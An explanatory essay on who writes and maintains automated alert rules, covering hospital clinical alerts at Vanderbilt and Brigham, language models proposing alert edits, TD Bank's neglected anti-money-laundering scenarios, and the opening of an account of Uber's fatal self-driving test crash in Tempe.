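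The people who receive alerts seldom help write the rules behind them. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston about how alerts are created. Requests often follow a safety incident or a regulator's demand. Clinical leads, who are practising doctors, review the requests from their hospital, and specialty committees for areas such as nursing and medication safety decide on them. A central information systems team then builds and maintains the alert. One clinical lead complained that the person who requested an alert is not there when the others design it.

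The committees approve the alerts, and they have reason to approve too many. If a patient comes to harm and no alert appeared, people may ask the committee why, whereas an unnecessary alert burdens a doctor at a keyboard. One committee member told Khan and Schnipper that the balance tilts towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". The study is small, and only four of about 444 clinicians answered the first invitation, so it is better evidence of how the process works than of how many people dislike it.

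### Nearly half a million alerts a week

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that before the programme VUMC had 419 alerts in use. They fired 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of those firings interrupted somebody. Clinicians accepted 9.1% of the interruptive alerts and 1.5% of all alerts, so about 39,000 interruptions a week did not lead to the recommended action.

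Such figures suggest a risk of alert fatigue. Siru Liu, a researcher at Vanderbilt, explains in Vanderbilt Health's *Chatbot Weighs In for Clinical Decision Support* (2024) that clinicians who receive a stream of unhelpful alerts may ignore all of them, including the one that matters. This is almost the opposite of automation bias, since people stop believing a system that is usually wrong, but in both cases they stop checking its output.

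However, a low acceptance rate does not prove that an alert is useless. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty specialists reviewed eight of the eleven and attributed four to regulatory requirements. Staff dismissed those four 86% to 96% of the time, but the hospital could not simply delete them.

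Hospitals also disagree on what counts as a bad dismissal rate. A member of Brigham's information systems team called an alert that people accept 20% of the time "a really good" one. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction*, published in February 2026, describes an alert that an organisation developed in phases through its committees and then removed within ten days. It fired 1,866 times in five days, and users dismissed it 91% of the time and complained that it disrupted their work. At VUMC, 91% was the average dismissal rate for all interruptive alerts.

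### The ten steps

VUMC already trained interested clinicians to change the health record system it had bought from the software company Epic. It had 70 of these "Physician Builders", some of them nurses and pharmacists. They could use the rule interface, but they had mostly built new things with it rather than improving old alerts. Many had not used the alert tools since their training, so the organisers made refresher videos.

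The organisers sorted the alerts into 141 groups, such as all the alerts about influenza vaccination, and put them on a list with their firing figures. Each volunteer chose one or more alerts and followed ten steps:

1. Read the alert's logic and find out when it fires and what it asks for.
2. Check how often it fires and how often people accept it, by department and type of user.
3. Look up who built it, why, and what they have changed since.
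4. See it as a recipient does, by reading a sample of firings and the comments people left when they dismissed it, and by writing to those who receive it most.
5. Review the medical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
7. Discuss the proposal with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the system.
9. Test the alert and release it.
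10. Measure the effect and share the results.

Steps four and five can conflict. McCoy and colleagues give the example of an alert about breast cancer screening. A radiologist or a breast surgeon can say whether its advice is sound, but family doctors, who usually order the screening, know whether the alert appears at a sensible moment.

The programme's sponsors decided on the changes volunteers proposed or sent them to the relevant clinical committee, according to VUMC's news report. McCoy and colleagues found that approval was generally quick and required few amendments, because every proposal came with the same analysis in the same format. A committee that receives only a complaint has to commission that analysis before it can decide.

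The 24 volunteers also included five who were not certified builders and could not use the rule interface. They studied the alerts and suggested changes, which informatics staff then made. One of the five, a primary care physician, found the alert that accounted for more than half of the programme's effect.

### What the two rounds changed

| | March to May 2020 | June to September 2020 | Total |
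|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left as they were | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Modified | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fall in weekly firings | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

The volunteers reviewed a fifth of VUMC's alerts over two rounds, with 8 people in one and 20 in the other. Four people evidently took part in both. One volunteer replaced an interruptive alert about children's high blood pressure with a small indicator beside the reading. Another made 26 improvements to an alert about checking a patient's medicines on admission.

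McCoy and colleagues report a 15.43% fall in alert firings, which is the sum of the percentages for the two rounds. Firings fell by 71,227 from the original 488,425, or 14.6%. The primary care physician removed a single unnecessary alert about chronic care management, which accounted for 40,813 of that drop. If that alert had stayed, the fall would have been about 6%.

These firings cannot all have been interruptive, although VUMC's news report says they were and the programme's name suggests that each one required a click. Only 42,982 alerts a week interrupted anyone before the programme, and influenza alerts made up 7,394 of those, so at least some of the 40,813 firings from the chronic care alert must have been messages that clinicians could ignore. McCoy and colleagues give no separate figure for the fall in interruptions, which would have been a better guide to how much time the programme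 saved.

The study had no comparison hospital, and the alerts were not chosen at random. The first round also began as the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States and disrupted ordinary care. McCoy and colleagues therefore used the alerts that nobody had modified for comparison. In their example, if the unmodified alerts fired 20% less often, the researchers counted only 80% of the drop in firings of the modified alerts.

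This correction works for turning an alert off, but it overstates the effect of editing one. Suppose an alert fired 1,000 times a week and the edit had no effect. The general decline would still reduce it to 800, and the method would attribute 80% of that drop, or 160 firings, to the volunteer, when the true figure is zero. The error doesn't affect the chronic care alert, so most of the reported total is probably correct.

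A larger gap is that McCoy and colleagues report only how often alerts fired, and fewer alerts do not necessarily mean better care. The programme was supposed to improve safety and reduce burnout, but the published results include neither patients' outcomes nor how clinicians felt. For a vaccination alert, the researchers could have counted how many eligible patients received the vaccine before and after the edit. In step ten, volunteers were supposed to watch such measures.

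Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the quality of an alert's logic affects treatment. *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls* describes a tool that prompts doctors to refer patients for exercise. The share of eligible patients who were exercising or had a referral dropped from 30.2% in July 2023 to 21.1% that December, while the alert was misfiring. It rose above 30% again after the alert was corrected. This timing is consistent with the faulty alert having caused the drop, though other things may have changed in those months.

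### Rules that stop without anyone noticing

Clinicians complain about alerts that appear too often, but they may not notice, and so not report, an alert that no longer appears when it should. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated several such failures in the record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital used before it bought a commercial one.

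One rule at Brigham concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can damage the thyroid. Guðjónsson, Jóhannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Amiodarone induced thyroid dysfunction*, followed 262 new patients in Iceland and found thyroid problems in 22.5% of them. The rule suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. It recognised the drug by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 somebody changed the code to 7099 in the drug list, but the rule still used 40.

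For the first year, the fault did not change the number of alerts. A patient who had started the drug in 2008 still had code 40 on file, so that patient's doctor kept receiving reminders. A patient who started in January 2010 had code 7099, and the first reminder, due in January 2011, didn't come. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code came off the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

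Adam Wright, one of the investigators, discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the system and the alert failed to appear for his test patients. Staff repaired it the next day. During the malfunction the alert fired 23,519 times instead of the expected 33,293, so about 29% of the reminders were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing reminders, because one patient can set off the same alert many times.

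The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and immediately found another failure: a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead poisoning had not fired for 850 days. Somebody, probably meaning to edit a different rule, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The system treated the empty conditions as false, which stopped the rule from firing. The hospital's change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

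By contrast, a software upgrade at the same hospital set off hundreds of thousands of extra alerts, including one that suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within days.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. Reports from users had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, continuing tests at nine and performance reports at six. None of the 29 was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The sample came from a mailing list and does not represent American hospitals in general. It may still understate the problem, because respondents could not report malfunctions that had gone unnoticed.

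How likely anyone is to notice depends on how the hospital has divided the work.

| Who is looking | An alert that fires too often | An alert that has gone silent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who receives alerts | Notices quickly | Notices only by remembering that an alert was due |
| Volunteer who picks an alert from a list | Sees it in the firing and override figures | Finds it only by choosing that alert and testing it |
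| Committee that approves changes | Hears of it if someone complains | Hears of it only if someone else has found it |
| Team that tracks the firing rate of every alert | Sees the rise | Sees a sudden stop, but may miss a slow decline |

Clickbusters' scoring drew volunteers away from broken alerts that never fired. Work on an alert could earn a volunteer up to 15 points: 4 for analysis, 2 for design, 4 for making the change and 5 for evaluating it. The organisers multiplied these points by the sum of two ratings from 1 to 10, one for the alert's complexity and one for its burden. They calculated burden from how often the alert fired and how often people overrode it. The influenza group had 10 for both, so a complete repair could earn (10 + 10) × 15 = 300 points. A broken alert that never fired would have a burden of 1. If its complexity was 5, repairing it would earn (1 + 5) × 15 = 90 points,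 even if it mattered more to patients.

The organisers' formula made sense for their aim of reducing the number of alerts. A hospital that wanted volunteers to find silent rules would have to reward something else, such as a large gap between the number of patients who meet a rule's conditions and the number of alerts. It could also leave the search to paid staff. Wright and colleagues recommend monitoring every alert, retesting old rules after any rule change or major upgrade, and having someone other than a rule's builder test it.

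### Prizes and paid hours

The first prize in each round was a $250 gift card. Some volunteers spent two hours on the work and others 20 or more, so a winner who put in 20 hours earned $12.50 an hour. The certificates and the letters of commendation the organisers offered to send to heads of department may have been worth more to a hospital doctor's career. The work also fit the job characteristics model in that a volunteer followed one alert from complaint to result.

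Much of the effort came from a few enthusiasts. In both the first and second rounds, the winner scored more points than the next two people combined (969 points in the first round). Most of the Physician Builders did not take part.

VUMC's informatics team remained responsible throughout for reviewing every alert on a schedule. McCoy and colleagues describe these reviews as "annual or semiannual", while VUMC's news report says they happened at least once every two years. In many cases a volunteer's review counted as the scheduled one. Three of the organisers also spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and staff contacted each volunteer roughly every other week. The two rounds therefore show what volunteers can add to a paid team, but not how they would manage without one.

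Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on Clickbusters, later described this sort of review as resource-intensive in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*. They also said its returns diminish quickly once reviewers have made the simple improvements, but returns did not diminish between the two rounds. Excluding the chronic care alert, weekly firings fell by about 1,030 per volunteer in the first round and 1,110 in the second, so the easy repairs had not yet run out.

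Vanderbilt's later papers use the records of the first two rounds to test whether software can do part of the reviewing. There seems to be no published report of a third round, though one may have taken place. Even so, the lack of a report illustrates the weakness of relying on volunteers, who can stop after one alert without neglecting any duty, while drug codes and medical guidelines keep changing.

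Reviewing the alerts need not take many paid hours. If the 24 volunteers averaged ten hours each, a guess within the range they reported, they spent about three hours per alert. At that rate, reviewing all 419 would take about 1,200 hours, roughly a year of one person's usable working time, plus the time of those who make and approve the changes. Brigham has people who maintain alerts, but Khan and Schnipper found no group there whose only task was to improve them. The information systems employee they interviewed admitted that the team had "probably slacked a bit in the maintenance", and wanted time to go back to each alert after six months.

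Parkview, an American health system, has tried to make reviews of new alerts automatic. In SeamlessMD's *Why deleting EHR alerts is the safest thing you'll do this year*, a software vendor's podcast notes, Parkview's Hasan Ahmad describes a single committee with explicit authority to retire alerts. Each new alert comes with a definition of failure. Staff check it after 30 and 60 days, and withdraw it if it still isn't working after 90. The committee therefore doesn't have to find a critic for every bad alert. Ahmad also says that "nothing bad happened" after the cuts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nothing bad seemed to be happening at Brigham either while the lead-poisoning alert wasn't firing.

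### Language models that propose the edits

Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT descriptions of seven alerts that Clickbusters volunteers had already reviewed, along with each alert's logic, and asked what exclusions or drugs it would add. ChatGPT produced 36 suggestions, and the volunteers' records contained 29 of their own. Five experts rated all the suggestions from 1 to 5 without knowing whether ChatGPT or the volunteers had made them.

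| Average rating | ChatGPT | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Useful | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Acceptable without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Overall | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Nine of the 20 best suggestions came from the model. Its strength was general medical knowledge. For an alert about live vaccines, for example, it suggested further drugs that weaken the immune system. One of the drugs it named does not exist. The volunteers' top suggestion was to send an alert about nausea after anaesthesia to "fellows" (doctors in specialist training) as well, which required little medical insight but some knowledge of who does what in the operating theatre. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. A better model would still need the local facts, which the volunteers had got from data on alert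 firings, comments and colleagues.

Other projects supply some of that information. In *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), a language model summarises the comments clinicians leave when they dismiss an alert. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a machine-learning model that Liu trained on two years of responses to alerts to predict which ones users would dismiss. She used the factors behind its predictions to generate changes to the rules. But a tired doctor's dismissal looks the same in the data as a well-judged one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) warns that methods which learn from users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions for this reason.

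A language model can also screen alerts one patient at a time. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a November 2025 review, describes a test on archived patient records in which Savage and colleagues' model cut unnecessary alerts about blood clot prevention by 20%. A model used this way becomes part of the rule, so a hospital that adopted it would need someone to watch for alerts it wrongly held back, which are as hard to notice as the missing thyroid reminders.

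In 2026 researchers moved on to having models write whole sets of rules. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, tested eight models on writing rules for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They did so because it is expensive to send drafts back and forth between developers and clinicians, whose main job is treating patients. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), the model only proposes rules, and a statistical procedure keeps or rejects each one according to how it performs on patient data set aside for testing. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), coding assistants draft rules that help execute clinical guidelines, tests guide the revisions, and the researchers review the code before they evaluate the system.

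These are research projects, and the researchers choose which rules to keep, either by their own judgment or with statistical tests. Testing a rule on old patient records can show that it picks out the right patients, but not whether a nurse will see the alert at a useful moment, which VUMC's volunteers asked their colleagues about. In a working hospital, the proposal would still have to go to someone like VUMC's sponsors or Brigham's committees.

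Approval also causes much of the delay. At Brigham, updating the alerts about contrast dye for scans to match a new hospital policy took months, and a proposal may wait a month for one committee and then be sent to another. A model that drafts an edit in seconds doesn't shorten that wait, and it can lengthen the queue. ChatGPT made about five suggestions per alert, which would be about 2,150 for all 419 of VUMC's alerts. The experts' ratings imply that most would need editing before a committee could use them.

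## TD Bank: money-laundering rules that were not updated

Employees at TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, told their managers for about a decade that rules for detecting money laundering were missing, out of date or switched off. Unlike the drug code change that stopped the thyroid reminder in Boston, these problems had been noticed, but the managers usually put off repairs to save money. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to federal crimes.

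Two documents from that settlement describe what happened. The bank accepted the first, the Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts*, as true when it pleaded guilty. The second is the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The bank neither admitted nor denied the facts that appear only in this order. No trial tested either account, and the managers they describe were not parties to the settlement.

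### How a scenario turns payments into work

A large bank has too many payments for people to review, so software checks them against rules called scenarios. Each scenario describes a pattern, such as large cash deposits by a business, and sets thresholds for the amount and the period. When transactions match the pattern, the software sends an alert to an analyst, who closes it or escalates it for investigation. If the bank suspects a crime, it must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. The money has usually moved by then, so the oversight is asynchronous in Baum and Laux's terms. A report can still help the police, and the bank can close the account.

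Suppose a bank has a scenario that raises an alert when a business deposits more than a set amount of cash within five days. An analyst spends half an hour on each alert and has 120 usable hours a month.

| Threshold | Alerts a month | Alerts that lead to a report | Hours of review | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 480 | 48 | 240 | 2 |
| $20,000 | 1,200 | 72 | 600 | 5 |
| $10,000 | 2,880 | 90 | 1,440 | 12 |

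If the bank lowers the threshold from $50,000 to $20,000, it finds 24 more suspicious cases a month and needs three more analysts. If it lowers the threshold again to $10,000, it finds only 18 more a month and needs another seven analysts. The bank can't know whether those 18 cases are worth seven salaries until somebody has looked at them.

Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many analysts the bank needs. But if the finance department has fixed the team at two people, the rule owner can choose the $20,000 threshold only by letting alerts pile up or by cutting the review time for each alert from 30 minutes to 12.

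A bank can test whether a threshold is too high by having analysts review a sample of transactions just below it and count how many should have been reported. Without this "below the line" testing, the bank with two analysts sees its 432 false alarms a month but doesn't know about the 42 cases that the lowest threshold would have caught.

### Who owned the rules

The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to name someone responsible for day-to-day compliance. From May 2019 to May 2023, TD's compliance officer was a woman the Justice Department calls Individual-2. Her duties included setting the budget and managing the staff for anti-money-laundering work in the United States, but she needed approval for her annual budget and every hiring decision from Individual-1, the chief anti-money-laundering officer at the Canadian parent. The technology team also reported to him, and she believed its work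 was outside her supervision.

| Person or group | Part in the rules |
|---|---|
| US compliance officer | Answered for compliance, without control of the technology team or the final say on money and hiring |
| Chief anti-money-laundering officer | Set the budget and priorities for the whole group, and supervised the technology team |
| Senior bank executives | Expected every department's budget to stay flat |
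| Compliance and technology staff | Proposed scenarios, but could not fund them |
| Boards of directors | Had ultimate responsibility for oversight, and heard of audit findings |

TD had separated the rule owner's duty from the authority to carry it out, but the compliance officer also did not use all the authority she had. According to FinCEN, she let a subordinate approve scenario changes and generally did not review those approvals. FinCEN found no evidence that she had ever complained to the boards about the structure.

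The chief officer had more power, but he too worked within what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", the expectation that no department's budget would grow from year to year. In 2019 he wrote to the executive responsible for his budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed essentially flat. The bank spent less on this work in the United States in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Both officers presented keeping within a flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments.

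### Almost nine years without a new scenario

The Justice Department says that from at least 2014 until late 2022, TD added no new scenarios, made no substantive changes to the thresholds of existing ones, and removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, which is consistent with the Justice Department's account only if they were all added before the freeze began. The two accounts agree that staff proposed six scenarios between 2017 and 2021 and that the bank put none of them into use.

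The chief officer blamed old technology, with some justification. An upgrade of the monitoring software was due to finish in October 2017 but took until December 2019, and the bank paused changes to scenarios during the upgrade. It then decided to replace the software and paused changes again. The replacement did not start running until August 2024. FinCEN attributes the delays mainly to underinvestment, and the Justice Department adds that the bank created no effective manual checks to cover the gaps.

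The largest gap was that, after about 2011, the software did not examine most cheques, transfers between TD accounts and domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and household bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it did not examine 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. Concentrating on larger payments could be sensible if a bank had studied the risks and chosen that policy, but TD had not systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008. In its own risk assessment, TD raised domestic ACH payments to "medium" risk in 2012, largely because nobody was monitoring them. An executive then rejected a proposal to start monitoring them.

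New products widened the gap. In 2017 TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged roughly $10,000 moving within five days. Zelle customers could send at most $10,000 in 30 days, so a launderer would have had to send nearly the full 30-day limit within five days to set off an alert. The bank nevertheless told its supervisor in 2021 that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. Its customers moved over $75 billion through the service, almost all of it unmonitored.

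TD had also switched off a scenario for large cash deposits by businesses in 2011, intending to recalibrate it and switch it back on, but it stayed off until late 2022. In the meantime, a network of supposed jewellery companies deposited more than $122 million in cash in a single account without triggering an automated alert. The Justice Department estimates that the old scenario would have produced about 161 alerts on that account over 13 months. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken about 80 hours, although the scenario would also have flagged honest businesses.

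More alerts might not have stopped the network. Branch employees twice reported its deposits as suspicious, but the bank filed nothing with FinCEN until law enforcement contacted it. FinCEN also found that investigators closed alerts on these customers when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed the two firms were in the same trade.

### What staff and auditors had told the bank

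In 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told TD to write procedures for developing new scenarios. That year the OCC and FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report a Ponzi scheme in time. In 2020 TD's internal auditors found that it still had no procedure for introducing a scenario. Three outside consultants criticised the monitoring between 2018 and 2021. In an internal chat in October 2021, a manager replied "Easy target" when a technologist asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank.

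The auditors found in 2018 that scenarios for high-risk countries relied on an outdated list. Managers responded by approving only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives", as FinCEN quotes them. Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add them. A later review found that including every high-risk country in the scenarios for cash machines would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. Managers were deciding which countries the bank would monitor based on the number of alerts, and hence the cost of analysts.

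By the beginning of 2018, the bank had also effectively stopped testing below its thresholds, which could have shown what it was missing. That year another American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly over its failure to test thresholds. Individual-2 assured a TD committee that her own staff did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold, but from 2018 to 2022 they tested only one of about 40 scenarios.

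### Responsibility without a budget

The compliance officer's job resembled what Karasek called high-strain work, because the bank kept growing and adding products while she could not hire anyone without permission. The two documents don't record how she felt about this, but they show how managers in her position can reduce the demands on themselves without reducing the risk.

One way to clear a backlog of alerts is to review them less closely. In 2018 the bank had over 70,000 overdue alerts. The next year, when a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", the chief officer responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor", according to FinCEN.

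TD also discouraged employees from reporting suspicious customers. Branch employees could refer such customers to the investigators, but by 2020 the understaffed team that read the referrals had a backlog. A manager let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about customers already under review, unless the activity changed or lasted more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank had accepted the activity. One of the customers under review was the network of Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through TD and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards. Late in 2020 a store manager urged regional managers to act, because the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions.

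Leaving the scenarios alone was even easier, because a missing rule adds no alerts to the backlog. Reports to the boards marked the alert backlog "red" from 2016 to 2019 and "green" in 2020, after the bank hired staff and paid overtime. The analysts had caught up with the alerts that the old scenarios produced, but the software was still not monitoring most payments. A director who saw only the colour would have thought the problem was solved.

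TD learned how much work it had been avoiding when it tested the replacement software in 2023. FinCEN says the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the expected volume. A flat budget had therefore limited the rules as effectively as an order to leave them unchanged, but it left less evidence because each postponed project looked like an ordinary saving. At a budget meeting in August 2019, managers listed delayed monitoring projects under "opportunities to reduce expenses".

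### The bank's guilt and the managers' responsibility

TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, to file inaccurate reports of cash transactions and to launder money. Its American holding company pleaded guilty to the programme and reporting offences. Together they agreed to a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty but credited $543 million in payments to other agencies against it. The OCC's penalty was $450 million (OCC, 2024), and the Federal Reserve's was $123.5 million. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), the combined payment was $3.1 billion.

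Corporate liability suits a failure shared by many people. The bank accepted responsibility for the acts of all its officers and employees, so prosecutors did not have to prove which of them had caused the gap in monitoring. But shareholders bear the cost of the penalty, and the managers appear in the documents only by number or job title.

Most of the people prosecuted have been accused of moving the money. By October 2024 the Justice Department had prosecuted two dozen people over the laundering schemes and charged two TD employees. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) reports that two former mid-level employees received prison sentences in July 2026 for helping to funnel nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts. In October a former employee of a Florida branch pleaded guilty to laundering about $4.8 million in return for small bribes, according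 to *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (Appel, 2026).

No one seems to have been publicly charged for leaving the scenarios unchanged. A civil case would be possible, because FinCEN can fine individuals for wilful violations and reckless disregard counts as wilful. The OCC's actions of October 2026 follow a similar pattern. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) lists two large corporate penalties for failures in compliance programmes, while the two individuals the agency barred were a teller and an operations processor at other banks, for embezzlement. One month's list is weak evidence, but theft by a clerk is much easier to attribute to one person than a failure to write a scenario.

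The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility apply differently to different people at TD. An analyst whose proposed scenario was refused knew about the problem but lacked the power to fix it. The compliance officer had limited power over money and technology, but she could have taken the gaps to the boards. Throughout 2020 she was also the only recipient of reports that repeatedly flagged companies in Sze's network for their huge purchases of bank cheques. She told investigators that she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives received them too. The chief officer had less excuse because he controlled both the technology team and the budget. The senior executives who insisted on flat costs had the most control over the money.

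FinCEN's order allows for penalties on individuals that stop short of prosecution. An independent monitor must review the bank's own investigation of who took part in the monitoring failures or failed to escalate them. The monitor can recommend discipline for current employees and the recovery of past pay from former ones. If bonuses reward managers for keeping costs flat, the risk of losing that money later gives them a reason to object at the time.

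### Too many alerts, or the wrong ones

Bankers often respond to such criticism by saying that most alerts are false and that regulators reward volume. Supervisors partly agree. FinCEN (2026), summarising a rule it proposed in April, calls a purely "check-the-box" approach unnecessarily burdensome and wants banks to move resources from lower to higher risks. The TD penalty also shows why a bank might file too many reports. FinCEN counted more than 6,000 late reports against TD, whereas a bank that files a pointless report loses only the time spent preparing it.

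At TD, however, false alarms were a reason to update the rules. One consultant found in 2019 that "outdated parameters" were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. TD applied the same dollar thresholds to a sole trader as to a Fortune 500 company. A threshold low enough to catch odd behaviour by the sole trader will constantly flag the large company, while one that suits the large company will miss the sole trader. Separate thresholds could have reduced false alerts and caught more crime, but the bank would have had to pay for new software and data before it saved anything on analysts.

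### Repairs and looser guidance

The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. Under the FinCEN order, it must also pay for the monitor, whom FinCEN selects, for four years. The monitor oversees a consultant who is searching transactions since 2018 for suspicious activity that TD failed to report, including payments that never set off an alert. This is in effect below-the-line testing done years late, and the consultant's report is due by April 2027. A separate review of the whole programme addresses the weakness in the compliance officer's job, because it must examine whether the officer has enough independence and resources, including authority to incur costs.

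BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that TD spent US$561 million on the American repairs this year and expects to spend US$350 million to US$400 million next year. On 3 December its chief executive, Raymond Chun, said he was confident that management would finish its planned actions in 2027. He also said the bank had beaten its general cost-cutting target by almost 90%, partly by using fewer outside resources. Repair spending should fall as the work finishes, but the cost of analysts and new scenarios should grow with the business, and TD plans to open 100 more American branches by the end of 2028. The total alone therefore can't show whether the rules now have a secure budget.

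American regulators have loosened their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, withdraws the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces the Fed's versions of both documents. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A simple cash threshold is therefore probably excluded, but a scenario that a bank has tuned statistically may be covered. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

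Banks still have to monitor transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act, but the change may remove one source of warnings. TD's own model validation in 2015 found its methods for adjusting scenarios statistically inadequate, and another in 2017 recommended that it look for missed crime as well as false alarms. TD adopted a new method after the 2015 validation but had largely stopped testing thresholds by 2018, so validation helps only if someone then pays for the work.

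Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026) explains that FinCEN's proposed rule would also require bank supervisors to consult the agency before taking significant enforcement action over money laundering. A bank with a properly established programme would face such action only for a "significant or systemic failure". According to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, that includes processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered, which would fit TD. Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* adds that banks could earn credit for using AI effectively in monitoring. The rule was still a proposal when the accounting firm BDO described it after the comment period closed in June.

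Large penalties have continued. Appel (2026) reports in *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations* that the Treasury announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America in October 2026 over money-laundering controls and alleged sanctions violations. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* describes American Express's alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over roughly a decade.

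BDO says the proposal would also require the person with day-to-day responsibility to be under American oversight. TD already had a compliance officer at its American bank, but her superior at the Canadian parent ran the budget and the technology team. A rule about where the responsible person is based would not by itself have given her control of either.

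## Uber's test car in Tempe: an overseer blamed for a system whose rules others wrote

TD Bank pleaded guilty as a company, and no manager seems to have faced charges over its neglected rules. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors instead charged the employee in the driver's seat. They brought no criminal case against Uber, whose engineers and managers had set the rules she worked under.

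On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, well away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own driving software. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone.

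### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car detected Herzberg with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser light.

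| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
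| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

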